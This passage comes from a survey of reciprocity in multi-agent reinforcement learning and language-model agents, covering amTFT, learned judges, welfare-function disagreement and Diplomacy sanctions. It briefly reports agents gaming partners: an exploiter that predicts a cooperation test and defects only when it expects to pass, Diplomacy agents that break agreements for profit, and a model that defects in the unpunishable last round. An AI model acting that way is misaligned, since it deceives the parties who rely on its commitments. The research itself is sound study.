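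Eccles and colleagues played 100 games of Coins with the final policies and averaged the network's scores for each type of action. The average was −0.35 for taking the other player's coin, −0.004 for taking one's own coin and 0.007 for actions that took no coin. The network separated thefts from harmless actions, although nobody had defined theft for it. But −0.35 is about a sixth of the 2 points that the victim loses. One reason may be that steps toward the imitator's coin also had negative scores, so part of the expected loss was counted before the innovator reached the coin.

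This check is useful because anyone with the network can repeat it on any action they can name. It is easier in Coins than in the other games, where an action's effect on other agents may appear much later. The check used the policies the agents had trained with, so it does not show how the network would score an unfamiliar partner.

### Correcting the judge by restricting the agent

The imitator trains the network on the innovator's games but also uses it to score its own games. If the imitator often takes an action that the innovator rarely takes, the network has little training data on that action, so its score is unreliable. amTFT's learned Q function has the same problem with thefts.

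Lerer and Peysakhovich dealt with unreliable scores for rare actions by improving the estimates, but Eccles and colleagues changed the agent's behaviour. Their imitator estimates the innovator's policy and receives a penalty for departing from it, which is largest for actions the innovator would almost never take. The network's scores for these actions remain unreliable, but the imitator has a reason to avoid them.

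They then removed parts of the design in Cleanup to see which ones mattered. Without the reward for matching kindness, imitators that copied the innovator's policy did no better than selfish learners. With only that reward, cooperation emerged in some training runs, but less consistently than with both parts. Copying alone therefore does not produce reciprocity, but it helps keep the judge within the situations it was trained on.

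Because the corrected imitator avoids whatever its partner never does, it cannot respond to a defection in a way that the partner has not used, a drawback that the experiments do not measure. The method also requires the two agents to have the same actions, observations and payoffs, and Eccles and colleagues say that it does not apply to asymmetric games. Even in Coins, they had to swap the colours in the innovator's view so that the network could score both players alike.

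### How clearly the imitators respond

Eccles and colleagues also measured how strongly agents in Cleanup influenced one another. They trained another network to predict the agents' actions from recorded games and used the strength of its internal connections as the measure. The innovator's influence on imitators was 0.97 with the hand-written score and 0.35 with the niceness network, compared with 0.27 between selfish learners.

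Eccles and colleagues read both results as evidence of reciprocity. The first is strong, but the second is only about 30% above the level for agents that have no reason to reciprocate. By this measure, a partner would find it much harder to notice that the imitators with a learned score were responding to its behaviour. This concerns legibility in Axelrod's sense, which means that a partner can work out an agent's pattern from its behaviour. The measure comes from a trained network, though, and Eccles and colleagues did not test whether partners found one kind of imitator easier to predict.

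### Clear switching or a rule that scales

Neither kind of imitator cooperated in Coins as well as amTFT, which Eccles and colleagues describe as near-perfect there. They believe amTFT does better because it switches between two distinct policies, so a partner that is still learning gets a clear response to a theft. An imitator adjusts its behaviour by degrees, which gives the partner a weaker signal to learn from.

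This explanation is plausible but untested. The two designs also differ in that amTFT starts with finished policies, while the imitators learn alongside their partners. A test of clarity alone would give both designs the same judge and policies and change only how sharply they switch.

Eccles and colleagues argue that their own design scales better to complex games, for three reasons:

- amTFT's rollouts need an accurate simulator of the game, which may not exist or may be too slow to run.
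- Training on the sum of rewards may not produce one cooperative policy per player. In Cleanup, the best arrangement has some agents cleaning while others eat, and nothing in the sum determines who does which.
- A partner may cooperate to some degree, and an agent that chooses between two policies cannot easily match that.

The second reason is the same weakness as the interchangeability assumption in the amTFT theorem. Eccles and colleagues did not run amTFT in Cleanup or Harvest, so the argument for better scaling rests on these points and on the imitators' success in those two five-player games. They suggest combining a learned measure of what to reciprocate with a switch between distinct policies.

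### Exact and learned models of a partner

A direct way to measure how much an agent loses by relying on a learned judge is to run it once with the true description of its partners and once with a learned one. This requires partners whose rules are known. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in a donation game. A donor chooses to give between 0 and 1 unit, losing 1 point per unit while the recipient gains 10. The recipient then publishes a rating of the donor, which later partners see.

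The partners follow fixed, hand-written rules, and the agent learns the best reply to them. To do this, it calculates how a change in its behaviour would alter its ratings and, through them, its partners' later gifts and its reward. If the agent has exact access to the partners' rules, it uses them in this calculation. Otherwise, it first trains a small network for each partner to predict that partner's gifts and ratings from what the agent has observed.

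In one test, both partners used a version of Stern Judging, so the agent should learn to give to partners with good ratings and refuse those with bad ones. The table shows how many training runs produced an action rule that depended on the recipient's reputation.

| Partner models | Runs | Runs with such a rule | Points per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rules | 5 | 5 | 3.25 |
| Learned during play | 3 | 1 | 2.56 |
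| Learned during play, with slightly randomised gifts | 3 | 0 | 2.71 |
| Learned from 100 games of random gifts, then frozen | 10 | 7 | 3.06 in the 7 successful runs |

Learning during play failed because the agent soon settled into cooperation and saw little of how its partners behaved in other situations. Lin and colleagues instead had the agent play 100 games with random gifts, trained the models on those games, and then kept the models fixed. This version also used more random variation in the gifts and longer training, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the first 100 games alone.

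They report that the seven successful runs reached 94% of the payoff with exact access. The other three ended with constant gifts and earned about 2.22 points, which brings the average over all ten runs to about 2.81 points, or 87%. In a test that looks harder, where the agent learned both its gifts and its ratings against different partners, learned models did as well as exact access, and the agent reached 99% of the payoff that Lin and colleagues use as their reference. The payoff lost by learning the partner's rule thus varies a great deal with the rule.

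The models' accuracy is a poor guide to this effect. On an even grid of inputs, the frozen models never differed from the true rules by more than 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their errors averaged about zero. Yet games simulated with them overstated the agent's reward by about 1 point per interaction, roughly a third of what it actually earned. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to small errors that compound over about 50 interactions, because each rating affects the next gift. An agent that keeps a running total, such as amTFT's debit, faces a similar problem, which testing its judge one decision at a time could miss.

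A reader can compare these learned models with the truth, because each has only a few inputs and the partners' rules are public. This is possible only because Lin and colleagues wrote the partners themselves. The agent's own policy is also a network, but a reader can plot its output as a curve against the recipient's rating. Lin and colleagues had not released the code when they published the paper.

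### An explicit model of the partner

The judge can also be a calculation with no training at all. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, propose an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which decides how much to care about a partner by inferring what the partner cares about. With one partner, it chooses the action that maximises

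U = own payoff + B × partner's payoff

where B is the agent's belief, between 0 and 1, that the partner follows this same rule. The alternatives in the basic version are a selfish type, which values only its own payoff, and an altruistic type, which always values both equally. The agent starts with B = 0.5, divides the rest equally between the other types, and updates by Bayes' rule after each action it sees.

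Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to bring the other player 3. It does so when its belief that the other player is a reciprocator is above one third. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume in most of their simulations that players make an unintended random choice 2.5% of the time. At that error rate, if Alice keeps her point on her first move, Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator falls from 50% to about 2.5%, and he stops giving.

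If Alice gives first, Bob's belief rises to 66%. If he then gives too and Alice keeps her point on her next move, his belief falls back to exactly 50% and he continues to give. If Alice instead keeps her point on her first move, cooperation ends. The agent has no separate setting for forgiveness, which results from how it updates its belief.

B is the belief that the partner is a reciprocator, so evidence that the partner is an unconditional altruist also lowers it. Once the agent is sure its partner is an altruist, it stops giving and only accepts gifts. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the agent a "parochial cooperator", which values only the welfare of players it recognises as its own type. A reader can see this behaviour in one line of the rule, but would need a suitable experiment to find the equivalent in a trained policy.

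In simulated evolution with games whose payoffs changed at every move, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type when pairs met for at least three rounds. With nine rounds, it outcompeted selfish players at error rates below 30%. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it also outcompeted tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift in most settings. Those three strategies no longer sustained cooperation when more than 10% of actions were mistakes, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still did at two to three times that rate.

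It was much more sensitive to errors of perception than to unintended actions. In simulations where everyone could watch every interaction but each pair met only once, selfish players took over when observers misread 7.5% or more of actions, while cooperation survived rates of unintended actions above 20%. To work out what Alice believes about him, Bob assumes that she saw the same events he did. An unintended action leaves this assumption intact because both see it, but a misreading breaks it without either of them knowing. This problem, known as private monitoring, also affects a judge that is explicit and fully readable.

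The Bayesian Reciprocator is also limited by its list of types. In the simulations, the agent's initial beliefs covered every type in the population, so it never met a partner that its model left out. If it met one, it would divide its belief among the listed types according to how well each fit, much as Wang and colleagues' network has to place every partner somewhere between its two training policies. But the Bayesian Reciprocator's list is written down, so a reader can see which types are missing from it.

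The agent also needs to know what each action is worth to both players. The simulated games provide these values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest extending the method to video games, which do not. In Coins, a designer would have to add a planner or a trained Q function to estimate the values, and the belief update could be interpreted only in light of those estimates.

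## Experiments on trained cooperative and punishing policies

A judge only decides when an agent changes policy. In designs like amTFT, the cooperative and punishing policies are two trained networks, so how an agent cooperates or punishes depends on what those networks have learned. Two agents with the same written rule and accurate judges can therefore still fail to cooperate.

### When there is more than one way to cooperate

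Lerer and Peysakhovich's amTFT theorem assumes that cooperative policies are interchangeable and that every pair of them divides the total reward in the same way. Coins roughly meets both conditions, since its cooperators may take different routes to a coin but each still collects the coins of its own colour.

The assumption can fail, for example, when two drivers meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but not if one keeps left and the other keeps right. If neither driver cares which side they use, this is purely a coordination problem. It becomes a bargaining problem if one driver prefers that both keep left and the other prefers that both keep right.

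Lerer and Peysakhovich leave both problems aside because the right arrangement will often depend on context. They note that a designer can train the cooperative policy on a different objective and leave the rest of amTFT unchanged. Two designers could then publish the same rule for agents trained on different definitions of cooperation.

### Agents with different welfare functions

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when such agents meet but have different welfare functions. A welfare function is a formula that scores an outcome for both players together.

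In their simplest game, two players repeatedly choose B or S and earn nothing if their choices differ. If both choose B, player 1 gets 4 points and player 2 gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. Three common welfare functions recommend three different outcomes:

| Welfare function | What it maximises | Recommended outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of the payoffs | Both choose B (5 points in total, against 4) |
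| Egalitarian | The lower of the two payoffs | Both choose S (2 points, against 1) |
| Nash | Product of the payoffs | A shared coin toss between the two (average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, product 4.5, against 4) |

The disagreement arises because the game is asymmetric. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for B, and 2 and 3 for S, every welfare function that treats the players alike would select the coin toss.

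Stastny and colleagues also made an asymmetric version of Coins, in which two coins appear at once. The two players must step onto the "cooperation coin" together to take it, while only the player of the matching colour can take the "disagreement coin". They earn the most in total by always taking the cooperation coin, but this benefits one of them more. A more equal solution lets the other player sometimes take a disagreement coin.

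The agents used amTFT with a cooperative policy trained either on the sum of rewards or on an inequity-averse welfare function, which subtracts a penalty for differences between the players' recent rewards. Stastny and colleagues simplified the judge to compare only immediate rewards, because long rollouts had made the debit so noisy that agents punished partners who had not defected. Lerer and Peysakhovich had found rollouts more reliable than a learned Q function, so a judge that works in one implementation may not work in another.

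In the Prisoner's Dilemma and ordinary Coins, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, they did slightly worse when they shared a welfare function and much worse when they did not. The table gives the scores in the asymmetric version of Coins, where 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two welfare functions and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate. Agents labelled "either" can switch between the two functions.

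| One player's agent | Partner: sum | Partner: inequity-averse | Partner: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different welfare functions scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which function. This is probably because the disagreement matters only when the less favoured player wants equality. That player takes disagreement coins, and a partner trained on the sum treats this as theft and punishes it. With the roles reversed, the less favoured player keeps taking the cooperation coin, so its inequity-averse partner's tolerance makes no difference.

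The judge makes the opposite mistake in the game with B and S. Suppose player 1 keeps choosing B to maximise the total payoff and player 2 keeps choosing S to equalise payoffs, so both earn nothing. Player 1's judge compares player 2's payoff of 0 with the 1 point player 2 would have earned from B, and records a loss of one point. Since amTFT's debit grows only when the other player gains, it never reaches the threshold, and the agents keep mismatching without punishing each other.

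An agent's welfare function doesn't always determine its policy either. In this game, some agents trained to maximize the sum of rewards settled on the equal outcome instead, and Stastny and colleagues discarded those runs. Keeping them would probably have lowered the scores for agents with the same welfare function. Agents trained with the method by Foerster and colleagues, which has no explicit welfare function, also settled on different outcomes in different runs. They then failed to cooperate with one another, although they all cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

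### Agents that can change their welfare function

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to give an agent a list of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one of them and picks again at random if its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes only if the partner's behaviour fits none of the functions on the list.

Two such agents scored 0.91 in the asymmetric version of Coins. In the game with B and S, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists shared no function. The designer has to write the list by hand, and the judge now has to distinguish a defector from a partner with a different standard of fairness.

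Flexibility also makes an agent easier to exploit. An agent that accepts both functions will follow the inequity-averse one if its partner accepts nothing else, so each designer has a reason to submit a short list.

Stastny and colleagues show that no agent design can avoid this trade-off. In the game with B and S, suppose that each of the two outcomes is an equilibrium between a pair of policies. If player 1 holds out for B against a partner who holds out for S, it can earn at most 2 points a move on average. If it could earn more, it would have a reason to leave the equal outcome, so that outcome wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same argument, player 2 can earn at most 1. Together they get at most 3 points a move, compared with 4 or 5 if they agreed. An agent that does better than this against stubborn partners can't be playing an equilibrium policy, so someone can take advantage of it.

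### Agreeing on the welfare function in advance

In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché propose that the people who deploy the agents (the "principals") agree beforehand on a welfare function and a class of learning algorithms. They built agents for this setting that keep learning after deployment. Each agent trains a cooperative network on the sum of both players' rewards and a punishing network on the negative of its partner's reward.

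The partner's policy changes as it learns, so a single uncooperative move proves little. The judge tests whether the partner is learning to cooperate by comparing how well two models explain its recent actions. One is a cooperative learner with some random exploration, and the other is a flexible network that can fit any behaviour. If the flexible model fits clearly better, the agent punishes for one episode of 20 steps.

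The different routes in Coins caused a problem here too. Training happens to give two equally short paths to a coin slightly different estimated values, and the cooperative model may turn this into a strong preference for one of them. A partner who takes the other path then looks like a defector. Clifton and Riché therefore added a hand-written rule that treats values within 0.25 of one another as equal.

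In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, two of these agents learned to cooperate with each other. They also reached cooperation with an exploiter built to predict the test and defect only when it expected to pass. The exploiter had more success over a shorter horizon of 4,000 moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns −1 a move and mutual defection −2. One principal chose how strict to make the test, and the other chose between an honest agent and an exploiter. In equilibrium, the first averaged −1.23 and the second −1.08, and the second chose the exploiter 12% of the time.

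An agreement on the welfare function would have prevented the score of 0.12 in the asymmetric version of Coins, but it can leave ties between outcomes. In the grid game where one player has to walk around the other, for example, a rule to maximise the sum doesn't determine which player should. Principals would also have to agree on how to break such ties, or train their agents together.

Some welfare functions are also harder to train on than others. Standard methods add up the rewards from each step, which works for a sum but not for the Nash product. If player 1 earns a point on one step and player 2 earns a point on the next, the product of their totals is 1, but the product at each step is 0. Both designs assume that each agent knows its partner's rewards, and Clifton and Riché point out that a principal could gain by misreporting them.

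### Cooperation in a circle

With more than two agents, an agent also has to decide whom to cooperate with. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* studies this in a game called Collect. Four agents each have a room where coins of different colours appear. An agent that picks up a coin of another agent's colour loses 1 point, and the owner of that colour gains 2. In one version, the agents can help each other in pairs, while in the circular version, each agent can help only the next one.

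Training produces a separate policy for each set of agents to help. With four agents, there are eight ways to choose which of the other three to help, and each additional agent doubles the number. A rule based on the graph of who can help whom then selects the policy.

The table shows the total reward of all four agents per 100 steps, and how much more one agent earns per 100 steps by cooperating than by defecting when the other three agents are of the given type.

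| Agent | Pairs: total | Pairs: gain from cooperating | Circle: total | Circle: gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2.5 | −15.7 | 2.1 | −15.5 |
| Ordinary tit-for-tat | 64.1 | 12.5 | 5.8 | −18.0 |
| Graph-based tit-for-tat | 67.1 | 16.8 | 65.3 | 18.8 |
| Always cooperate | 67.8 | −17.8 | 67.8 | −17.8 |

Ordinary tit-for-tat works in pairs but fails in the circle, because the agent that receives help can never return it to the giver. The graph-based rule does almost as well as unconditional cooperation in both versions, and it makes cooperation worthwhile.

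The result depends on a judge that knows who is helping whom. A separate test compared agents that were told this with agents that had to infer it from the trained Q functions. In the circle, inferring it lowered the total only from 64.9 to 57.9, but the gain from cooperating fell from 14.5 to −16.0. Safety fell from about zero to −14.1, close to the −15.2 of an agent that always cooperates. With the learned judge, the agents nearly became unconditional cooperators, and most of this damage doesn't show up in the total. The test had just three runs of 500 steps, but the drop is several times larger than the variation between them.

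### A fixed amTFT agent as a teacher

Punishing policies vary across papers as much as cooperative ones do. Lerer and Peysakhovich's punishing policy takes every coin it can. Stastny and colleagues trained theirs to minimize the partner's reward, which it can do in their asymmetric version of Coins by waiting, so that neither player collects anything.

Training a new agent against a punishing policy can show whether the punishment works. Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed one player in Coins as a teacher and trained a selfish learner from scratch as its partner. Learners learned to steal whether the teacher always cooperated or always defected, though they learned more slowly with the defector because it took most of the coins before they could reach them. Only the learners paired with amTFT learned to cooperate, and both players then earned more.

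This is stronger evidence than amTFT's score against a fixed defector, because a learner can look for weaknesses the designers did not think of. It also shows that harsh treatment teaches a learner nothing unless the learner can see that its own behaviour affects how it is treated.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tried the same test in Pong but could not complete it. The threat of punishment matters there only if the learner gives a lot of weight to distant rewards, and their training algorithm was unstable at that setting.

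The same rule can deter a learner in one game and not in another, because the punishing policy does its damage at different speeds. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's Pong games, two defectors lose 7 points each and two cooperators lose 1, so each player loses about 6 more points a game under mutual defection, or 0.006 points a step if the game lasts 1,000 steps. If rewards count for 1% less with each step, as in the original Pong training, an equally skilled learner loses only roughly 0.6 points even under endless punishment, less than the 1 point it gains by scoring a single goal. The threat outweighs the goal only if the discount is below about 0.6% a step. In Coins, a learner punished for taking its partner's coins starts losing coins within a few dozen steps.

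### Sanctions for broken agreements in Diplomacy

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game* Diplomacy, tested punishment in a much larger game. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Before each turn they can make agreements, which they are free to break, and then they all move at once.

The agents rely on two networks, trained first on human games and then by reinforcement learning. A policy network proposes moves, and a value network estimates each player's chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues then froze both networks and wrote the negotiation rules by hand. In one version, two agents can agree not to attack each other on the next turn. In the other, they agree on exactly which moves each will make.

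Agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. But agents that broke their agreements whenever it seemed profitable won two to three times as often as agents that kept them.

Kramár and colleagues tested two responses. One kind of agent stops negotiating with a player who has broken an agreement. The other, the sanctioning agent, also changes its goal for the rest of the game. It chooses the move that maximises

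own chance of winning − α × the deviator's chance of winning

with α set to 1. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 15%, while another gives them 18% and 10%. The differences are 5 and 8 points, so a sanctioning agent picks the second move and gives up 2 points of its own chances to take 5 from the deviator.

The sanctioning agent never forgives, like the grim trigger that failed in Coins. This is workable because its judge makes no mistakes, since a move either is on the agreement's list of permitted moves or is not. A player can therefore tell in advance exactly which moves will trigger sanctions, but it is much harder to predict what the sanctions will be. If the value network had put the deviator's chance after the second move at 14% instead of 10%, the agent would have chosen the first move.

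Deviators won much less often than sanctioning agents when the sanctioning agents outnumbered them. Kramár and colleagues then tuned a deviator against six sanctioning agents. This deviator breaks an agreement only when the immediate gain is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. With non-aggression agreements, the best version kept 99.8% of them and won 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents. With agreements on exact moves, it kept 99.7% and won 1.0% more often. Without draws, a 1.7% advantage would mean winning about 14.5% of games, compared with an even share of 14.3%.

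This deviator usually broke agreements late, on average around turn 82 of games that lasted 101 turns. It won about 53% of the games in which it did so, but that figure is weak evidence about the value of breaking agreements, because the agent waited until it was already in a strong position.

Two things limit the result. The deviator had only two thresholds to tune, so a more flexible one might find better opportunities to deviate. Sanctions also lower the rewards of the agents that impose them, and Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium. If the agents kept learning, some might stop punishing.

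### Testing agents on unfamiliar partners

Most of these tests use partners from the same training procedure as the agent. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a suite that tests agents with partners they have not met before. It has more than 50 games, including versions of Coins, Cleanup and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and more than 250 test scenarios. Researchers may train their agents in a game for as long as they like before the test. The main score is the average reward of the agents under test. In some scenarios these agents are in the minority, which shows whether they can pick up the conventions of a group they have just joined.

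For several two-player games, including Coins, Agapiou and colleagues trained five agents together instead of two. An agent that has to work with four others is less likely to depend on one partner's habits. This makes cooperative policies more interchangeable but doesn't guarantee that they will work with an unfamiliar partner.

The test partners need to behave in a known way, but a designer can't simply write down how to play from screen images. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes the first version of *Melting Pot*, in which the designers define some partners' goals in terms of game events, such as one player zapping another or eating an apple, and train a network to achieve them. A hand-written controller can then choose which goal such a partner pursues at each moment, much as amTFT's top-level rule chooses between two policies.

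A partner trained this way could still behave strangely with an unfamiliar agent, so the designers included some training bots that were likely to end up behaving like the agents under test. They mostly left these bots out of the final scenario. How well this works depends on how accurately they guessed the behavior of agents that other people will build later. Anyone can check a partner more directly by counting events, such as how many apples it eats after a controller tells it to eat apples. A goal such as "cooperate" is harder to check because it may not match any single event.

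### Readable policies in place of trained ones

In a small enough game, a designer could write the cooperative policy by hand as well. In Coins, the policy could be: "If the coin is your colour, walk to it along the row and then along the column. Otherwise, keep off it." This always takes a shortest route, but it loses a little time because the player doesn't wait in a good position. On the five-by-five board, a new coin is on average 3.2 steps from a random square and 2.4 steps from the centre. Lerer and Peysakhovich's coins take about ten steps to appear once the board is empty, so a pair of such players would collect about 6% fewer coins than a pair that waited in the centre, though another line in the policy would recover most of that.

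When nobody can write the policy directly, a designer can distil it from a network by recording the network's choices in many states and fitting a decision tree to copy them. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, so a reader can follow a small one from start to finish, which makes it easier to inspect than the network. But the tree copies only what the network did in the recorded states, so its behaviour after a theft is no more reliable than the network's. Copying errors also add up across players. If two trees each match their networks in 95% of states and their errors are independent, both match in only about 90%, which matters most where the players have to coordinate.

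Readable policies lose far more performance in large games. According to Kramár and colleagues, researchers have worked on Diplomacy programs since the 1980s, mostly with hand-written rules, and these programs remained far behind human players. A network trained to imitate human games then beat the best of these programs by a wide margin. A Diplomacy player has at least 10²¹ legal actions each turn, so a decision tree that chose well among them would probably be much too large for anyone to read.

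## Experiments with language models that apply or write a reciprocity rule

A decision tree makes a trained policy readable by copying it. Language models, networks trained on large amounts of text, offer another way to get a readable policy because they can follow written instructions without training in the game. A designer can write the reciprocity rule into the model's prompt (the text it receives before answering), for example "cooperate unless your partner defected", and ask the model for each move. The model must then decide what counts as a defection. The designer can also ask the model to write a complete strategy as program code, which people can read and test before using it.

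### How often models reciprocate without a written rule

The broadest measurement of reciprocity in language models is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026). Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, most of them for ten rounds. The newest models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ten of the games are about cooperation, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games, in which four players choose how much to pay into a pot that grows and is shared equally. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponents included 13 fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

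The prompt describes the payoffs in sentences and gives the number of rounds and every earlier move. It labels the options with neutral letters such as J and F and contains no reciprocity rule. A model that reciprocates therefore has to infer from the payoffs which letter means cooperation.

Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated in the round after its opponent cooperated and in the round after its opponent defected. The models fall into six classes based on these two rates.

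| Class | After cooperation | After defection | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Above 60% | Below 10% | Claude Opus 4.6: 92.8% and 4.5% |
| Grudge-holder | Above 60% | Below 3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 62.8% and 0.4% |
| Moderate reciprocator | At least 40%, but outside the classes above | Lower than after cooperation | GPT-4o Mini: 67.2% and 18.3% |
| Weak reciprocator | 20% to 40% | Lower than after cooperation | GPT-5.3: 34.0% and 1.8% |
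| Unconditional defector | Below 20% | Below 10% | GPT-5 Mini: 10.5% and 2.8% |
| Anti-reciprocator | Any | Higher than after cooperation | Llama 3.3 70B: 14.3% and 22.2% |

An instruction to cooperate unless the partner defects would describe roughly what Claude Opus 4.6 already does, but very different behaviour from GPT-5 Mini's. Affonso did not test such an instruction, so the rates measure each model's default behaviour and not how well it would follow a stated rule.

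The measurement also requires a judgment about what counts as defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the letter the opponent chooses shows whether it defected. In the public goods games, players contribute 0 to 10 tokens, so a researcher has to choose a cut-off. In another of the ten games, players choose whether to go to a bar, which pays off only if fewer than 60% of them go, and neither choice is clearly a defection. The published rates pool all ten games.

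### What the two rates leave open

By these thresholds, tit-for-tat is a grudge-holder, because it cooperates after 100% of cooperative moves and 0% of defections. Affonso compares the grudge-holders to grim trigger, but the cooperation rate after defection doesn't distinguish grim trigger from tit-for-tat, because neither ever cooperates right after a defection. They differ only once an opponent goes back to cooperating. If an opponent defects only in round 3 of ten, eight of its cooperative moves are followed by another round. Tit-for-tat cooperates after all eight, and grim trigger after only the first two. Gemini 3 Flash, another grudge-holder, cooperated after 83.6% of cooperative moves, which could fit either strategy, depending on how many of its opponents defected early and then returned to cooperation.

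For the largest models, which played each fixed opponent only once per game, the distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders also depends on a few moves. The published rates and counts imply that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after 5 of 181, a difference of three moves that puts them in different classes. GPT-4.1 cooperated after 3 of 195 and meets the threshold for a grudge-holder, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

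Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds but in none of the tenth and last, when its opponent could no longer punish it. The last round accounts for one in nine of the measured responses, so if Gemini 3 Pro's opponents cooperated equally often throughout, it cooperated after about 87% of their cooperative moves before the last round, compared with 77.5% overall. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for this model, though a model that kept playing tit-for-tat to the end would look much the same. The rule "Cooperate unless your partner defected" makes no exception for the last round, but a reader can't tell from it whether the model will make one anyway.

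Small lapses add up when both players make them. If two agents both responded at Claude Opus 4.6's rates in every round, they would start at full cooperation, cooperate about 59% of the time in the tenth round and settle at 38% in a long match. Affonso tested the largest models only against fixed strategies, so the study doesn't show whether cooperation between two of them would decline like this.

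### The same test on successive models

The table shows how the two rates changed within model families. The models in each row faced the same kinds of opponents.

| Family | Models, oldest first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, small | GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 67.2%, 62.9%, 10.5% | 18.3%, 5.6%, 2.8% |
| OpenAI, large | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 | 72.2%, 34.0%, 64.8% | 1.5%, 1.8%, 4.8% |
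| Gemini Flash | 2.0, 2.5, 3 | 12.5%, 54.0%, 83.6% | 6.1%, 11.1%, 0.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 3, 3.1 | 77.5%, 62.8% | 2.8%, 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.5, 4.6 | 88.7%, 91.7% | 8.8%, 4.1% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6 | 90.4%, 92.8% | 4.1%, 4.5% |

Only the Claude models stayed close to their predecessors. Among OpenAI's large models, the rate after cooperation halved and then almost recovered. Affonso attributes the differences mainly to how each developer trains its models but notes that the data cannot establish the cause.

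A stated rule might narrow these gaps. Until someone tests this, a designer who replaces the model has to measure the agent's behaviour again, even if the prompt stays the same.

### Different words for the same game

Language models can respond to the language of the instructions and the names of the moves, neither of which affects tit-for-tat. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) gave models identical rules and payoffs in several languages and identified the strategies they played. Prompts in Arabic produced the most unconditional defection, followed by Vietnamese, while English and Chinese prompts favoured win-stay-lose-shift. The order of the languages was similar for Claude, Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o. The paper concludes that language matters more than the choice of model, but a stable order shows only that the effect is consistent. Multiplying every payoff by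 ten would not change how tit-for-tat plays, but it may change how a language model plays. Affonso cites evidence that language models' cooperation varies with the stakes, which is also the subject of *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026).

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a test that separates the effects of wording from those of the game. A model plays a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with fixed payoffs, either against four fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, or against a copy of itself. The researchers vary the model's persona, the wording of the instructions and the format in which it sees earlier moves, and run each condition 30 times. Affonso planned similar checks, with different cover stories and personalities, but did not run them at scale.

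*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) prints two wordings in full. One names the options "Cooperate" and "Defect", and the other offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person "for personal gain". The payoffs are the same, so tit-for-tat prescribes the same moves in both. But under the second wording, a model can punish a defector only by choosing the option described as exploitation. If it avoids that option, it will look more forgiving than under the first wording, even against an opponent who makes the same moves.

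Overall cooperation rates can hide such differences. A player who tosses a coin on every move cooperates half the time, and so does a tit-for-tat player whose partner cooperates half the time. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) therefore places models in the networks of an earlier human experiment and compares them with people on both the group's cooperation and how individuals respond to their neighbours. As its title indicates, the models resembled people in the first respect but not the second.

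A prompted model often writes out reasons with its move, but a single explanation can misrepresent how the model usually plays. Affonso collected more than half a million of these texts. In the paper's example from Claude Opus 4.6, the model cooperates with an opponent who has just defected, on the grounds that cooperation benefits both in the long run. But the model cooperated after fewer than 5% of defections, so the example makes it look far more forgiving than it was.

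### Strategies written as programs

A designer can ask a model to write a program instead of asking it for a judgement on every move. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, partly because of earlier evidence that models choosing one move at a time failed to notice even an opponent who was copying them. Each model described strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in words, with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and GPT-4o turned the descriptions into Python. The researchers checked the programs by hand before running them.

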